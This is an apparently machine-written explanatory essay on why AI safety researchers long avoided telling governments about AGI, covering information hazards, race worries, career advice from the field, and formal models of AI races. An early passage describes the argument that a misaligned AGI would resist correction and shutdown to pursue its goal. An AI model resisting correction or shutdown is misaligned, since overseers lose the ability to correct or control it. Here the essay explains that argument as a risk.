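# Why AI safety researchers avoided raising AGI with governments, and why they stopped

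## What was kept quiet, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In the 2010s, a small group of researchers and funders thought that someone might build AGI within a few decades, and that it might be dangerous and might determine which states held power. Most did not press the issue with governments. Some feared that officials would rush to build AGI, others feared that officials would laugh at the idea, and others had nothing specific to ask for. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most stopped holding back, and many began openly briefing legislators and national-security officials.

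This expectation was an informal norm of discretion about what sensible people in the field would say to those in power. Nobody wrote it down as a rule, and they followed it to very different degrees.

### AGI, and why a state might want it

Definitions of AGI vary, and the outcome of an argument can depend on which one is used. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives AI systems the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people, and scores them from 0 to 100%. The systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares competing types of definition, describes their abilities as "jagged", strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories. A loose definition was enough in the 2010s, since people were arguing about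 a machine that did not exist.

The case for danger rests on two claims that researchers at Oxford put into academic form early in the decade. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decent behaviour. The second is that some things, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help with nearly every goal. Steve Omohundro had already argued this in 2008, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Together the claims imply that a machine with a slightly wrong goal and more skill than its overseers would have a reason to resist correction, and perhaps the means, even without malice. Many people rejected the argument, including some of its proponents' colleagues at Oxford. Eric Drexler, for example, argued in 2019 that engineers would often have little need to build AI as an agent with goals of its own.

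The case for AGI as a strategic prize goes back at least to the 1960s. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". If that is right, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close. A year later Cecil Maxwell predicted that nations would invest in powerful thinking machines and that any nation that succeeded would become a major world power.

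It is hard to explain to a defence official why it matters that AGI could escape its makers without also saying that whoever gets it first may dominate everyone else. The second claim is close to a sales pitch for building AGI, which undercuts the warning. Much of the silence among AI safety researchers grew out of this difficulty.

### The organisations

The oldest of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals, but he later decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on how to make such AI safe.

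The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history (Sandberg, 2024), FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* came out of discussions at FHI.

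From the middle of the decade, much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, according to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. By this it meant AI whose effects on society would rival those of the Industrial Revolution.

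Two other groups worked on policy rather than on AI systems themselves. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says that the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it within FHI in 2018. It succeeded a 2016 Yale group and a 2017 Oxford programme, and became an independent non-profit in 2021. On 28 February 2019, Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* announced the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's founding grant was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, and two more grants in 2021 took the total to about $102 million.

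The same people worked at several of these organisations. Jason Matheny, CSET's first head, had been at FHI before running the US intelligence services' research agency. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then held a research affiliation with GovAI. A field this small can have a norm that nobody announces, and one funder's caution could have spread through its grants. It is less clear how far that happened. Berger and Oehlsen say they backed many grantees who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies, and that they saw this as a strength.

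### Harm from true statements

Bostrom also supplied the vocabulary. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The term means less than people tend to assume. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a plain guide to the paper, stresses that a hazard is a risk and that the harm may never come. Its author added in the comments that a hazardous truth can still be worth telling when the benefits are large enough.

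Bostrom describes several ways information can be dangerous. The danger can lie in details, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a bare idea, such as that fission could power a bomb. Another is the attention hazard, where pointing at something raises the danger even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search countless ways to do harm for the effective ones, so anyone who singles out the most potent does part of that search for them. The AI field took its working model of this kind of caution from biosecurity.

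AGI fits only the attention hazard. Nobody could have kept the idea secret, because Good, Maxwell and many novelists had published it decades before. Researchers instead avoided telling governments that the idea now deserved serious money and fear.

Bostrom also warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. The paper's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

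### Three reasons for saying nothing

The race worry assumes that officials would listen. If they were told that AGI might be decisive, they would fund it and rush it, their rivals would do the same, and safety would lose out to speed. On this view, a persuasive speaker would do more damage than an unpersuasive one. The worry is a reason to avoid discussing AGI with officials, but not other topics such as privacy or faulty software. It weakens once states are already racing, though they could still go faster.

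The credibility worry is the opposite, that officials would not listen and would remember the speaker as a crank. Bostrom called this the signaling hazard. Academics can lose standing they deserve by working on subjects that attract crackpots, so serious ones avoid those subjects and society loses the work of its most able people. This worry is a reason for patience, good credentials and sober language more than for silence, and it hardly applies to someone whose reputation can withstand the damage. It should fade as the subject becomes respectable, but it has been slow to do so. According to MIRI (2024), several people had told its communications manager during the previous year to "hoard status and credibility points" and not to waste any on being weird.

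The readiness worry was that an official would believe the researcher and ask what to do, and the researcher would have no answer. Its clearest statement is in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) by Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this area. Muehlhauser could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning not knowing whether success would be good or bad.

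Muehlhauser's example is a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so it is worth 40 units on average. If half of those successes turn out to do 100 units of harm in the long run, the grant still achieves its aim as often as before, but its average value falls to zero (0.2 × 100 − 0.2 × 100).

Not knowing which policies to ask for is a good reason not to lobby for a particular law, but a weak reason not to tell an official that the subject matters, since a researcher can say "we don't yet know what you should do." That reason no longer applies once somebody has a list worth asking for. About two years later, Muehlhauser offered a list in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* and remarked that much had changed. In the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one contributor defended the earlier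 lack of a plan by arguing that any plan would have become outdated every couple of years.

The race worry and the credibility worry can't both come true in the same meeting, because an official who thinks a researcher is a crank won't start an arms race on that researcher's advice. A researcher who doesn't know how an official will react can reasonably hold both worries. But together they make every reaction short of the ideal one a reason not to speak, and that kind of argument is easy to keep using after the facts have changed.

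In practice, the reasons for keeping quiet overlapped. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it listed among the risks that drawing attention to security and emerging technologies, including AI, could cause harm by prompting premature regulation. This is an attention hazard, but the fear here was of bad regulation rather than an arms race. The same page also lists concerns about races, and about officials who pursue technological superiority and mistake it for safety. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, reasoning that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully.

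### Four ways of keeping quiet

Someone who believed that AGI might be decisive could choose not to raise it. This is the simplest form of reticence and the hardest to document, because it leaves no record.

Others raised the subject but avoided the word "AGI", writing "advanced AI" or "transformative AI" instead. That can be evasion, but "transformative AI" also has its own meaning. Muehlhauser defined it by its effects and said explicitly that it does not assume anything as radical as AGI. A few narrow systems connected to American and Russian nuclear command could qualify if they were the main cause of an accidental war. So a think-tank paper that leaves out "AGI" is weak evidence of concealment.

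Researchers could also discuss nearer problems without saying why they cared about them. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it would fund work on immediate issues if the work might improve the odds that transformative AI would go well, whether or not the grantee had any interest in that. A congressional aide reading a grantee's paper would have had to look this up. MIRI has made the more direct charge that many people at other organisations agree with it in private and give "the watered-down version" in public. MIRI wrote this while defending its own decision to be blunt, so it may have overstated how many do this.

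Finally, people could be frank with anyone who asked and still not campaign. MIRI, for example, focused on research and on reaching technical audiences for most of its history, and made policy and public communication its priority only in 2023. In 2024 it asked those who had "largely kept silent" to start by talking to their friends and family.

The three reasons do not justify all four practices equally. The race worry, if sound, justifies both not raising AGI at all and not campaigning. The credibility worry is a decent excuse for using a milder word. None of the three does much to justify concealing a motive from an official who asks about it, and the readiness worry does not justify it at all.

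The norm always had open exceptions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, published an open letter on AI in 2015, and Elon Musk warned a meeting of US governors in 2017 that AI could threaten human existence. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and FHI staff appeared before the British parliament. In 2019 GovAI said that it "actively advises governments", and listed events involving the US Congress, the House of Lords and the European Parliament. The norm could survive these engagements, because advising a parliament about AI is not the same as telling it that AGI could decide who rules, but they show that the field was not hiding from governments.

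### Dates, 2009 to 2026

- **2009:** Bostrom begins a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI gets out of hand and eventually becomes *Superintelligence*.
- **2011:** Bostrom publishes the paper on information hazards, and FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI.
- **2014:** *Superintelligence* appears.
- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter and holds a conference in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy starts work on AI safety.
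- **2017:** Musk warns the governors. Oxford's Governance of AI Program begins.
- **2019:** CSET opens in Washington.
- **2020:** Muehlhauser describes sign uncertainty.
- **2021:** GovAI leaves Oxford.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT on the last day of November.
- **2023:** Another Future of Life Institute letter starts a wave of calls for a pause. MIRI turns to policy. Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States and China both sign its declaration.
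- **2024:** FHI closes on 16 April, after years of friction with its Oxford faculty.
- **2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving on 18 November. A month later the US defence act for 2026 becomes law, and it orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. LawAI describes the committee's task as making policy on advanced AI and AGI.
- **2026:** The committee's deadline falls on 1 April, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

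## What researchers advised one another in writing, 2009 to 2022

The discretion norm was informal, so the best evidence of it from the time is what researchers wrote to one another about how much to tell governments. Their advice appeared in conference papers, forum posts and career guides, nearly all of which officials could have read. Few researchers recommended silence outright, and those who did usually hedged.

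### Arms control for software

In the late 2000s several writers wanted governments to slow down work on very capable AI, to leave time to make it safe. Enthusiasts for the technology replied that this would fail because countries compete, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined where the nuclear comparison fails for software as capable as a skilled human. Carl Shulman, who was at MIRI by 2011, wrote it for an academic conference on computing and philosophy. Only states can agree to arms control, and they can't do so unless they know there is something to control.

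In an extended abstract for a book about the singularity, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that drones and similar weapons don't upset the balance between leading militaries, because a country that is slightly behind can still deter attack with older weapons. An intelligence explosion, they argued, would speed up the development of other technologies. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI and use it to accelerate its research. Rivals a few months behind could end up many generations behind in technology, and the leader might then be able to disarm them safely, even if they had nuclear weapons.

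Shulman and Armstrong also thought that racing would make accidents more likely. An AI disaster would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner, so each state would have a reason to trade safety for speed. The states least worried about the danger would tend to lead. An AI treaty would therefore be more valuable than a nuclear treaty, but also harder to enforce. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every country that signed.

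Shulman and Armstrong set out the whole worry about a race without advising anyone to keep quiet. They asked what would happen if states took AI's potential seriously, and their answer was alarming enough that a reader might have decided to keep states from doing so. They did not draw that conclusion themselves. They thought agreements could be highly beneficial if they averted a race, and they used an open blog to publish their account of how a country could win lasting dominance. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later modelled the race formally in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

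### Asking two people first

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik asked whether anyone should publicise the issue. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with MIRI's supporters, and later revised it as a paper for the Foundational Research Institute, a small research group.

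Tomasik thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first, and that hostility between them would make them reckless. He suggested that donors consider charities that promote international cooperation. A friend warned that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave less time to work on safety.

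There was a little evidence for the friend's view. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US Army academy at West Point, and had asked whether the military might try to prevent such AI. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. But this was one conversation, and the people in it would not have made the decision.

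Tomasik said the concern deserved to be taken seriously. He also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several people can act alone, so one person's overly optimistic judgement is enough for the action to happen. If open discussion proved too dangerous, he wrote, people could "encourage international cooperation without explaining why". This would conceal their motive, which is the least defensible form of the discretion norm, but Tomasik offered it only as a fallback.

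Tomasik's own gut feeling was that talking was "not too risky". He reasoned that very powerful AI was already a staple of popular films, so nobody could contain the basic idea, and that governments would have to understand the technology before they could restrict it or verify a treaty. If they started thinking decades ahead, they would be less likely to panic, and a country that held back to negotiate would lose little ground. He had heard only one friend object to public talk about arms races, but he added that this might be selection bias, because people who think a subject too dangerous to discuss don't discuss it. The same bias affects all the evidence in this section.

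In a comment on the LessWrong version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one reader asked whether Tomasik had really posted an idea publicly when "should we discuss this publicly" was one of its open questions. Tomasik answered that he had first consulted two people privately, and the general view was that posting on LessWrong would do more good than harm. He did not think telling governments was obviously bad either, since their involvement might curb a free-for-all among private developers, but he wanted "careful consensus on a decision like that before moving ahead".

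This is the clearest description from the time of how the norm worked. People checked with a few others before they posted and put off approaching governments until the community agreed, though the norm did not forbid anything. Tomasik did not say who would have to agree or how anyone would know when they had, so waiting for consensus could go on for a very long time.

The other readers were divided. One thought governments might overlook AGI until it was too late for them to build it first, and that if this seemed to be happening, "we should probably encourage it". Another worried that nobody can warn of AI's dangers "without bragging of their power". A third quoted passages from their own book, *Singularity Rising*, in which an American president orders hydrogen bombs dropped on China to stop its AI programme, so the scenario that the friend wanted to keep quiet had already been published.

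### Bostrom's advice

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the danger famous in 2014, so he can hardly have believed in hiding it, but the book's advice to readers was restrained. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a LessWrong summary of the last chapter, Bostrom wanted people to work on things that would be good in many possible futures and on many moral views, and where extra effort would make a real difference. Two objectives met these criteria. The first was strategic analysis, above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show an apparently helpful policy to be harmful. The second was building a capable group of supporters, including well-informed donors, who took the future seriously and could act on new information.

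This plan, whose two objectives do not include lobbying governments, responds to the worry about readiness. If a single new idea might reverse the value of a policy, it makes sense to look for such ideas before asking governments for anything, and meanwhile to gather people who can move quickly later.

Four years later Bostrom gave the same view to officials in person. According to TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018), he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that superintelligence was coming and could wipe out the human race, but that governments could do little yet to control it. The article's main point was that it was too early for them to try to regulate it. People who worried only about readiness could still raise the subject with governments, as Bostrom did.

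### Staying out of the mainstream

In 2017 a LessWrong user noticed that recent episodes of *Doctor Who* touched on AI gone wrong, and wondered whether it was good for such ideas to spread. The user argued that AGI would seem laughable as long as people associated it with *Terminator*, but that once they believed its first maker could take over the world, an arms race would come sooner and safety research would have less time to catch up. The user concluded that people who wanted to avoid a race should try to keep the subject out of the mainstream.

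This argument treats officials' dismissal of AGI as a kind of protection, because officials who laugh at AGI will not race to build it. The user was unsure about the argument, since mainstream attention also brings talented researchers and government money. They asked only that people think it through before spreading awareness further.

The replies were sceptical. One reader called the argument very weak and asked why awareness among political leaders should lead to a race rather than cooperation. Another, who was also unconvinced, tried to make the best case for it by arguing that everyone working on AGI should be educated but the general public left alone, because persuading the public would be like shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. A third doubted that LessWrong had any real influence on mainstream opinion. Musk's warning to the US governors about AI the same year lends this last reply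 some support.

### The career guide

Young people who wanted to work on AI policy at that time probably started with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In about 2017 it published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, by Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI. The guide included all three reasons for restraint.

He warned that readers who talked up AI as a way to get ahead of rivals might bring an arms race closer, and that poor analysis or sensational language could discredit the field. He thought research would probably do more good than advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected that advocacy might become critical later, but that it would probably be years before putting long-term policy into practice mattered as much as research.

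But Brundage recommended jobs at the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and the Pentagon's research agencies, and he did not tell anybody to avoid governments. His warning about races was against promoting AI's strategic advantage "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation", so researchers could still tell officials about the advantage if they also made the case for cooperation. He advised caution and detailed discussion with experts.

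The guide itself showed how hard the race warning was to follow. In an appendix, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy said he thought the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far was the idea that very fast progress might give someone, or some AI system, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The guide was online, so anyone could read this praise for the idea that was dangerous to promote.

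### Flynn's "wide consensus"

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) gave the fullest statement of the norm. Carrick Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. He published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2017, in a personal capacity, for people who already wanted to work on AI policy and kept asking what they should do.

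Flynn told most of his readers to wait, because the basic questions were too tangled for anyone to say which policies would help, and very few people were good at untangling them. He called this work "disentanglement research" and admitted that he had tried it and failed. Until somebody made progress on it, he wrote, putting policy into practice was "mostly stalled". He described "a wide consensus in the community" that it was important not to act or propose concrete policy prematurely, apart from a few robust recommendations.

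He wrote that nobody knew, for example, whether intellectual property law should be tighter or looser for machine learning, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether governments should fund more AI research or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong answer would be hard to undo, because legislators rarely pass the opposite of a law that somebody has just persuaded them to pass. He added that "it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it."

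Flynn thought only three requests to governments were safe to make: fund safety research, commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. Flynn tentatively added a fourth, which was to fund joint international research projects in fairly neutral countries, with open membership. One reviewer thought this part of the essay might be controversial. Brundage, who also read a draft, commented that big new projects could leak information and politicise the issue, and suggested that governments might instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections.

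The third request, to avoid an arms race over AI, is riskier than it looks because an official will want to know why anyone would race, and the honest answer is that the winner might gain a great deal. Tomasik had recognized this problem in 2013, when he considered promoting cooperation without giving the reason, but Flynn did not discuss it.

Flynn reported that thoughtful people had made "at least minimally plausible arguments" that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. The same people, or others like them, had argued that regulation and antitrust law might be bad and that invasive surveillance might be good. Flynn found all of this counter-intuitive and stressed that the arguments were tentative and meant to explore the possibilities. So in 2017 insiders were discussing the danger of drawing attention to AI as one odd idea among many. Flynn also listed information,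 attention and reputation hazards among the subjects that still needed research.

Flynn advised readers to spend the wait gaining skills and taking influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, so that they could mobilise quickly once the strategy became clear. He thought the window for action might be very narrow. He did not say what they should tell their colleagues in the meantime, so it is unclear whether he wanted them to keep quiet about why they had taken the jobs or thought they would have nothing to propose yet.

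Flynn was in a position to know what the field thought. He thanked twelve people for comments on drafts, including Allan Dafoe, Luke Muehlhauser and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, while noting that they did not necessarily endorse the essay. He recorded their disagreements in endnotes, and none was about whether the consensus existed. But the consensus was narrower than the discretion norm. People agreed not to push concrete policies too early, which reflects the readiness worry and part of the race worry. Flynn did not claim a consensus against telling officials that AGI might matter.

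His essay and the 80,000 Hours guide are also better read as one circle's opinion than as two independent ones. Both authors worked at FHI, each commented on the other's draft, and Dafoe and Michael Page commented on both.

That circle's advice spread, however, and other posts on the forum were still linking to the essay in November 2021. At some point Flynn added "No longer endorsed" at the top, without a date or an explanation. He may have changed his mind about waiting, or just decided that the job advice was out of date, so the label is weak evidence that he came to think the restraint was wrong.

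### The case against waiting

A commenter who claimed "an inside vantage point" on policy wrote the best reply to Flynn at the time. The commenter argued against the consensus but accepted that it existed, which is useful evidence that it did.

The commenter mainly argued that somebody would make AI policy whether or not the cautious people took part. China had released a national AI plan a few months earlier, Washington think tanks were hiring, and officials who had ignored AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, had noticed when Vladimir Putin talked about AI's strategic importance. If AI strategists held back, people who cared less about rigour or human welfare would give the advice and build reputations that would bring them more influence later. Flynn had argued for waiting because path dependence makes early mistakes hard to reverse, and the commenter replied that the same was true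 of being absent early on.

Speaking first also had an advantage, because first impressions tend to stick. It would probably be good if policymakers heard about AI as a safety problem before they heard about it as a source of military advantage. This answers the worry about a race, because if officials are going to hear about AI anyway, researchers who stay silent only leave it to others to tell them. The argument depends on officials hearing about AI anyway, and in September 2017 the evidence for that was mostly about AI in general, not AGI.

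The commenter made two smaller points. Publishing a proposal lets critics improve it long before it becomes law, and mistakes do less damage when they are made early and can still be reversed. The commenter asked people to decide how much uncertainty they were prepared to accept, and did not call for immediate action.

Others doubted that the waiting would ever end. One asked whether disentanglement could make policy goals clear enough, and suggested starting small and learning from the results. Another, who had experience of the medical establishment, predicted that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it from scratch would produce nonsense that anyone with years in the field could refute in minutes. This reader argued that if AI strategy depends on how governments behave, people should learn by dealing with governments on less important issues. This criticism is strongest against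 the readiness worry, because the people waiting for a good plan were avoiding some of the experience they needed to make one. Flynn's advice to take government jobs partly answers it.

### Private documents

Researchers also discussed these questions outside public essays. Brundage told his readers to talk to people already working on AI policy because much of the analysis "has not been published yet", and Flynn quoted from an unpublished draft by Dafoe.

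A LessWrong contributor heard from a source about a fair amount of non-public discussion of AGI strategy and policy. Some of it was private only because it took a long time to turn into a paper. People held back the rest because they worried about information hazards, and about one person releasing something that others thought dangerous. The contributor later got access to a small sample of these discussions in Google Docs. All of the documents seemed to be written on the assumption that a reasonable investment in safety could make AGI safe, and that the main problem was to stop developers from racing and neglecting safety. Many technical researchers had begun to doubt that any feasible investment would be enough, and thought the world might have to limit or halt AI development. The two groups did not seem to know how much they disagreed.

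This second-hand account of a small sample confirms that some people withheld documents for the reasons we would expect from the norm, but it doesn't cover what the documents recommended telling governments. The public texts probably understate how cautious the field was, because the most cautious people would have been the least likely to write about it openly.

### What the 60% meant

On 19 December 2022, nineteen days after the release of ChatGPT, Siméon Campos posted *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022). It compared the strategies suited to a world in which someone builds AGI before 2030 with those suited to a world in which AGI comes later. It listed "Avoid publicizing AGI risk" for the pre-2030 world, with 60% beside it.

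According to a note to the post, the 60% is the likelihood that silence is more promising if AGI comes soon than if it comes later. It is not the likelihood that silence is right, so someone who thought silence was a mistake on both timelines, but a smaller mistake if AGI came soon, could still have written 60%.

| Strategy | Suits AGI arriving | Confidence that it suits that timeline better |
|---|---|---|
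| Promote a security mindset in AI companies | before 2030 | 85% |
| Reach out to senior researchers and highly motivated young people | before 2030 | 80% |
| Beware of large-scale coordination efforts | before 2030 | 80% |
| Focus on corporate governance | before 2030 | 75% |
| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public | before 2030 | 60% |
| General community building | after 2030 | 90% |
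| Build an AI safety community in China | after 2030 | 80% |
| Coordinate with national governments | after 2030 | 65% |

Silence has the lowest figure in the table, close to 50%. Campos based his argument for it entirely on the race worry. A campaign about AI's dangers would also draw attention to its power, and so could persuade governments to enter the race. If AGI was many years off, governments would find out anyway, so campaigners might as well emphasise the risks. If it was close, governments might not find out in time to join the race, and Campos thought they were also too slow to do much good. He meant the advice to apply only if governments knew little about AGI. If they were already discussing it, he thought talking about accidents was probably a good strategy.

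Misha Yagudin, who commented on the post, found the numbers confusing because a recommendation can't be true or false, so it is unclear what its probability would be. He thought it more useful to ask how much better a strategy would do on one timeline than the other. Campos replied that he had hesitated between giving vague probabilities and giving none. Haydn Belfield disagreed that governments would stay uninvolved. He expected them to have a central role whenever anyone came near advanced AI, and noted that the EU's draft AI Act already proposed duties for companies that sell general-purpose systems.

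Karl von Wendt, a science fiction novelist with a forthcoming book about AGI risk, strongly disagreed with the advice to avoid publicity. He argued that anyone able to build AGI was already trying to, and that a shared understanding of the danger was the best hope of slowing them down. Campos answered that policymakers had no idea what was going on. He estimated that the largest training runs cost no more than about $200 million, and said that even France could put $50 billion into AGI and speed it up considerably. He strongly recommended that von Wendt talk to people in industry and policy before publishing, because such a book could substantially raise the chance of catastrophe. Belfield agreed with Campos on this.

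Von Wendt said the book would come out anyway. He thought it was far too late to keep the subject quiet, and doubted that his novel would have much effect. But he offered to let people in AI safety read the English translation first.

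## The formal argument for saying nothing

Two pieces of theory from FHI bear on whether to tell governments about AGI. One is a mathematical model of a race to build AI, which Tomasik cited in his essay on arms races. The other explains why a group of well-meaning people will act too often if each trusts their own judgement. Bostrom co-wrote both, and neither contains advice against telling governments. Concluding from them that researchers should say nothing takes several more steps, some of which are unsound.

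### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

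A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The n teams are then in identical positions, so they all settle on the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

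- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team gets e more if the AI is its own. The gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
- If the team was going to win anyway, it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. That costs ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting more equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More enmity lowers s because losing the race hurts more. More teams lower it because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

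A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the more capable it is. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader considers only its gap to the runner-up, and cuts safety when that gap is small. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2, meaning that the full range of capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

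| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues point out exceptions to this pattern. If μ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% when both teams know each other's capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

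### From the model to silence

The result is a reason not to publish a detailed comparison of American and Chinese progress, but it has no bearing on whether to tell an official that AGI matters. Someone might read it as a case for silence because telling governments about AGI would bring in new teams, hostile to one another, and give everyone more knowledge. The knowledge in the model, though, is of how capable each team is. Every team already knows that the prize exists and is racing for it.

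The number of teams is a better reason for silence, since a government that starts a programme is a new competitor. How much one more competitor matters depends on how many there are already. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were surely far weaker than a superpower's programme would be, but the model can't represent that difference because it draws every team's capability from the same range. A government might also reduce the number of teams by taking over or merging private projects. A commenter on Tomasik's essay argued that two states at least have a chance of agreeing on a treaty, unlike a crowd of private developers.

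The model's treatment of enmity gives an argument against silence. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival efforts into joint projects, and they warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Arranging a joint project between states also requires telling them what it is for.

### Changing the assumptions

The race model's results depend mostly on three assumptions: the highest score always wins, a disaster is never worse than losing to one's bitterest enemy, and each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others' choices. Later models relax each of these assumptions.

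Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the contest, along with a measure of "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is extremely high, their results match the original ones. When it is lower, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. In their worked example, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. Part of the original result still holds, since knowing no one's capability is never riskier than knowing only one's own.

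Lower decisiveness also generally makes races safer, since a state gains little by cutting corners if the outcome is mostly luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of a technology, when nobody is sure how much extra effort will help. AGI in the 2010s seems to fit. If so, the model gives less reason to fear a reckless race in the years when researchers were most careful to avoid starting one.

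Their historical cases also show what can happen when a state has to guess. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans rushed to catch up. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, includes the choice of whether to speed up at all, which matters most for the worry about a race. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates,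 the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 when they could have had 7 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2, accelerating while the rival holds back leaves a country worse off, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once its rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its chance of winning.

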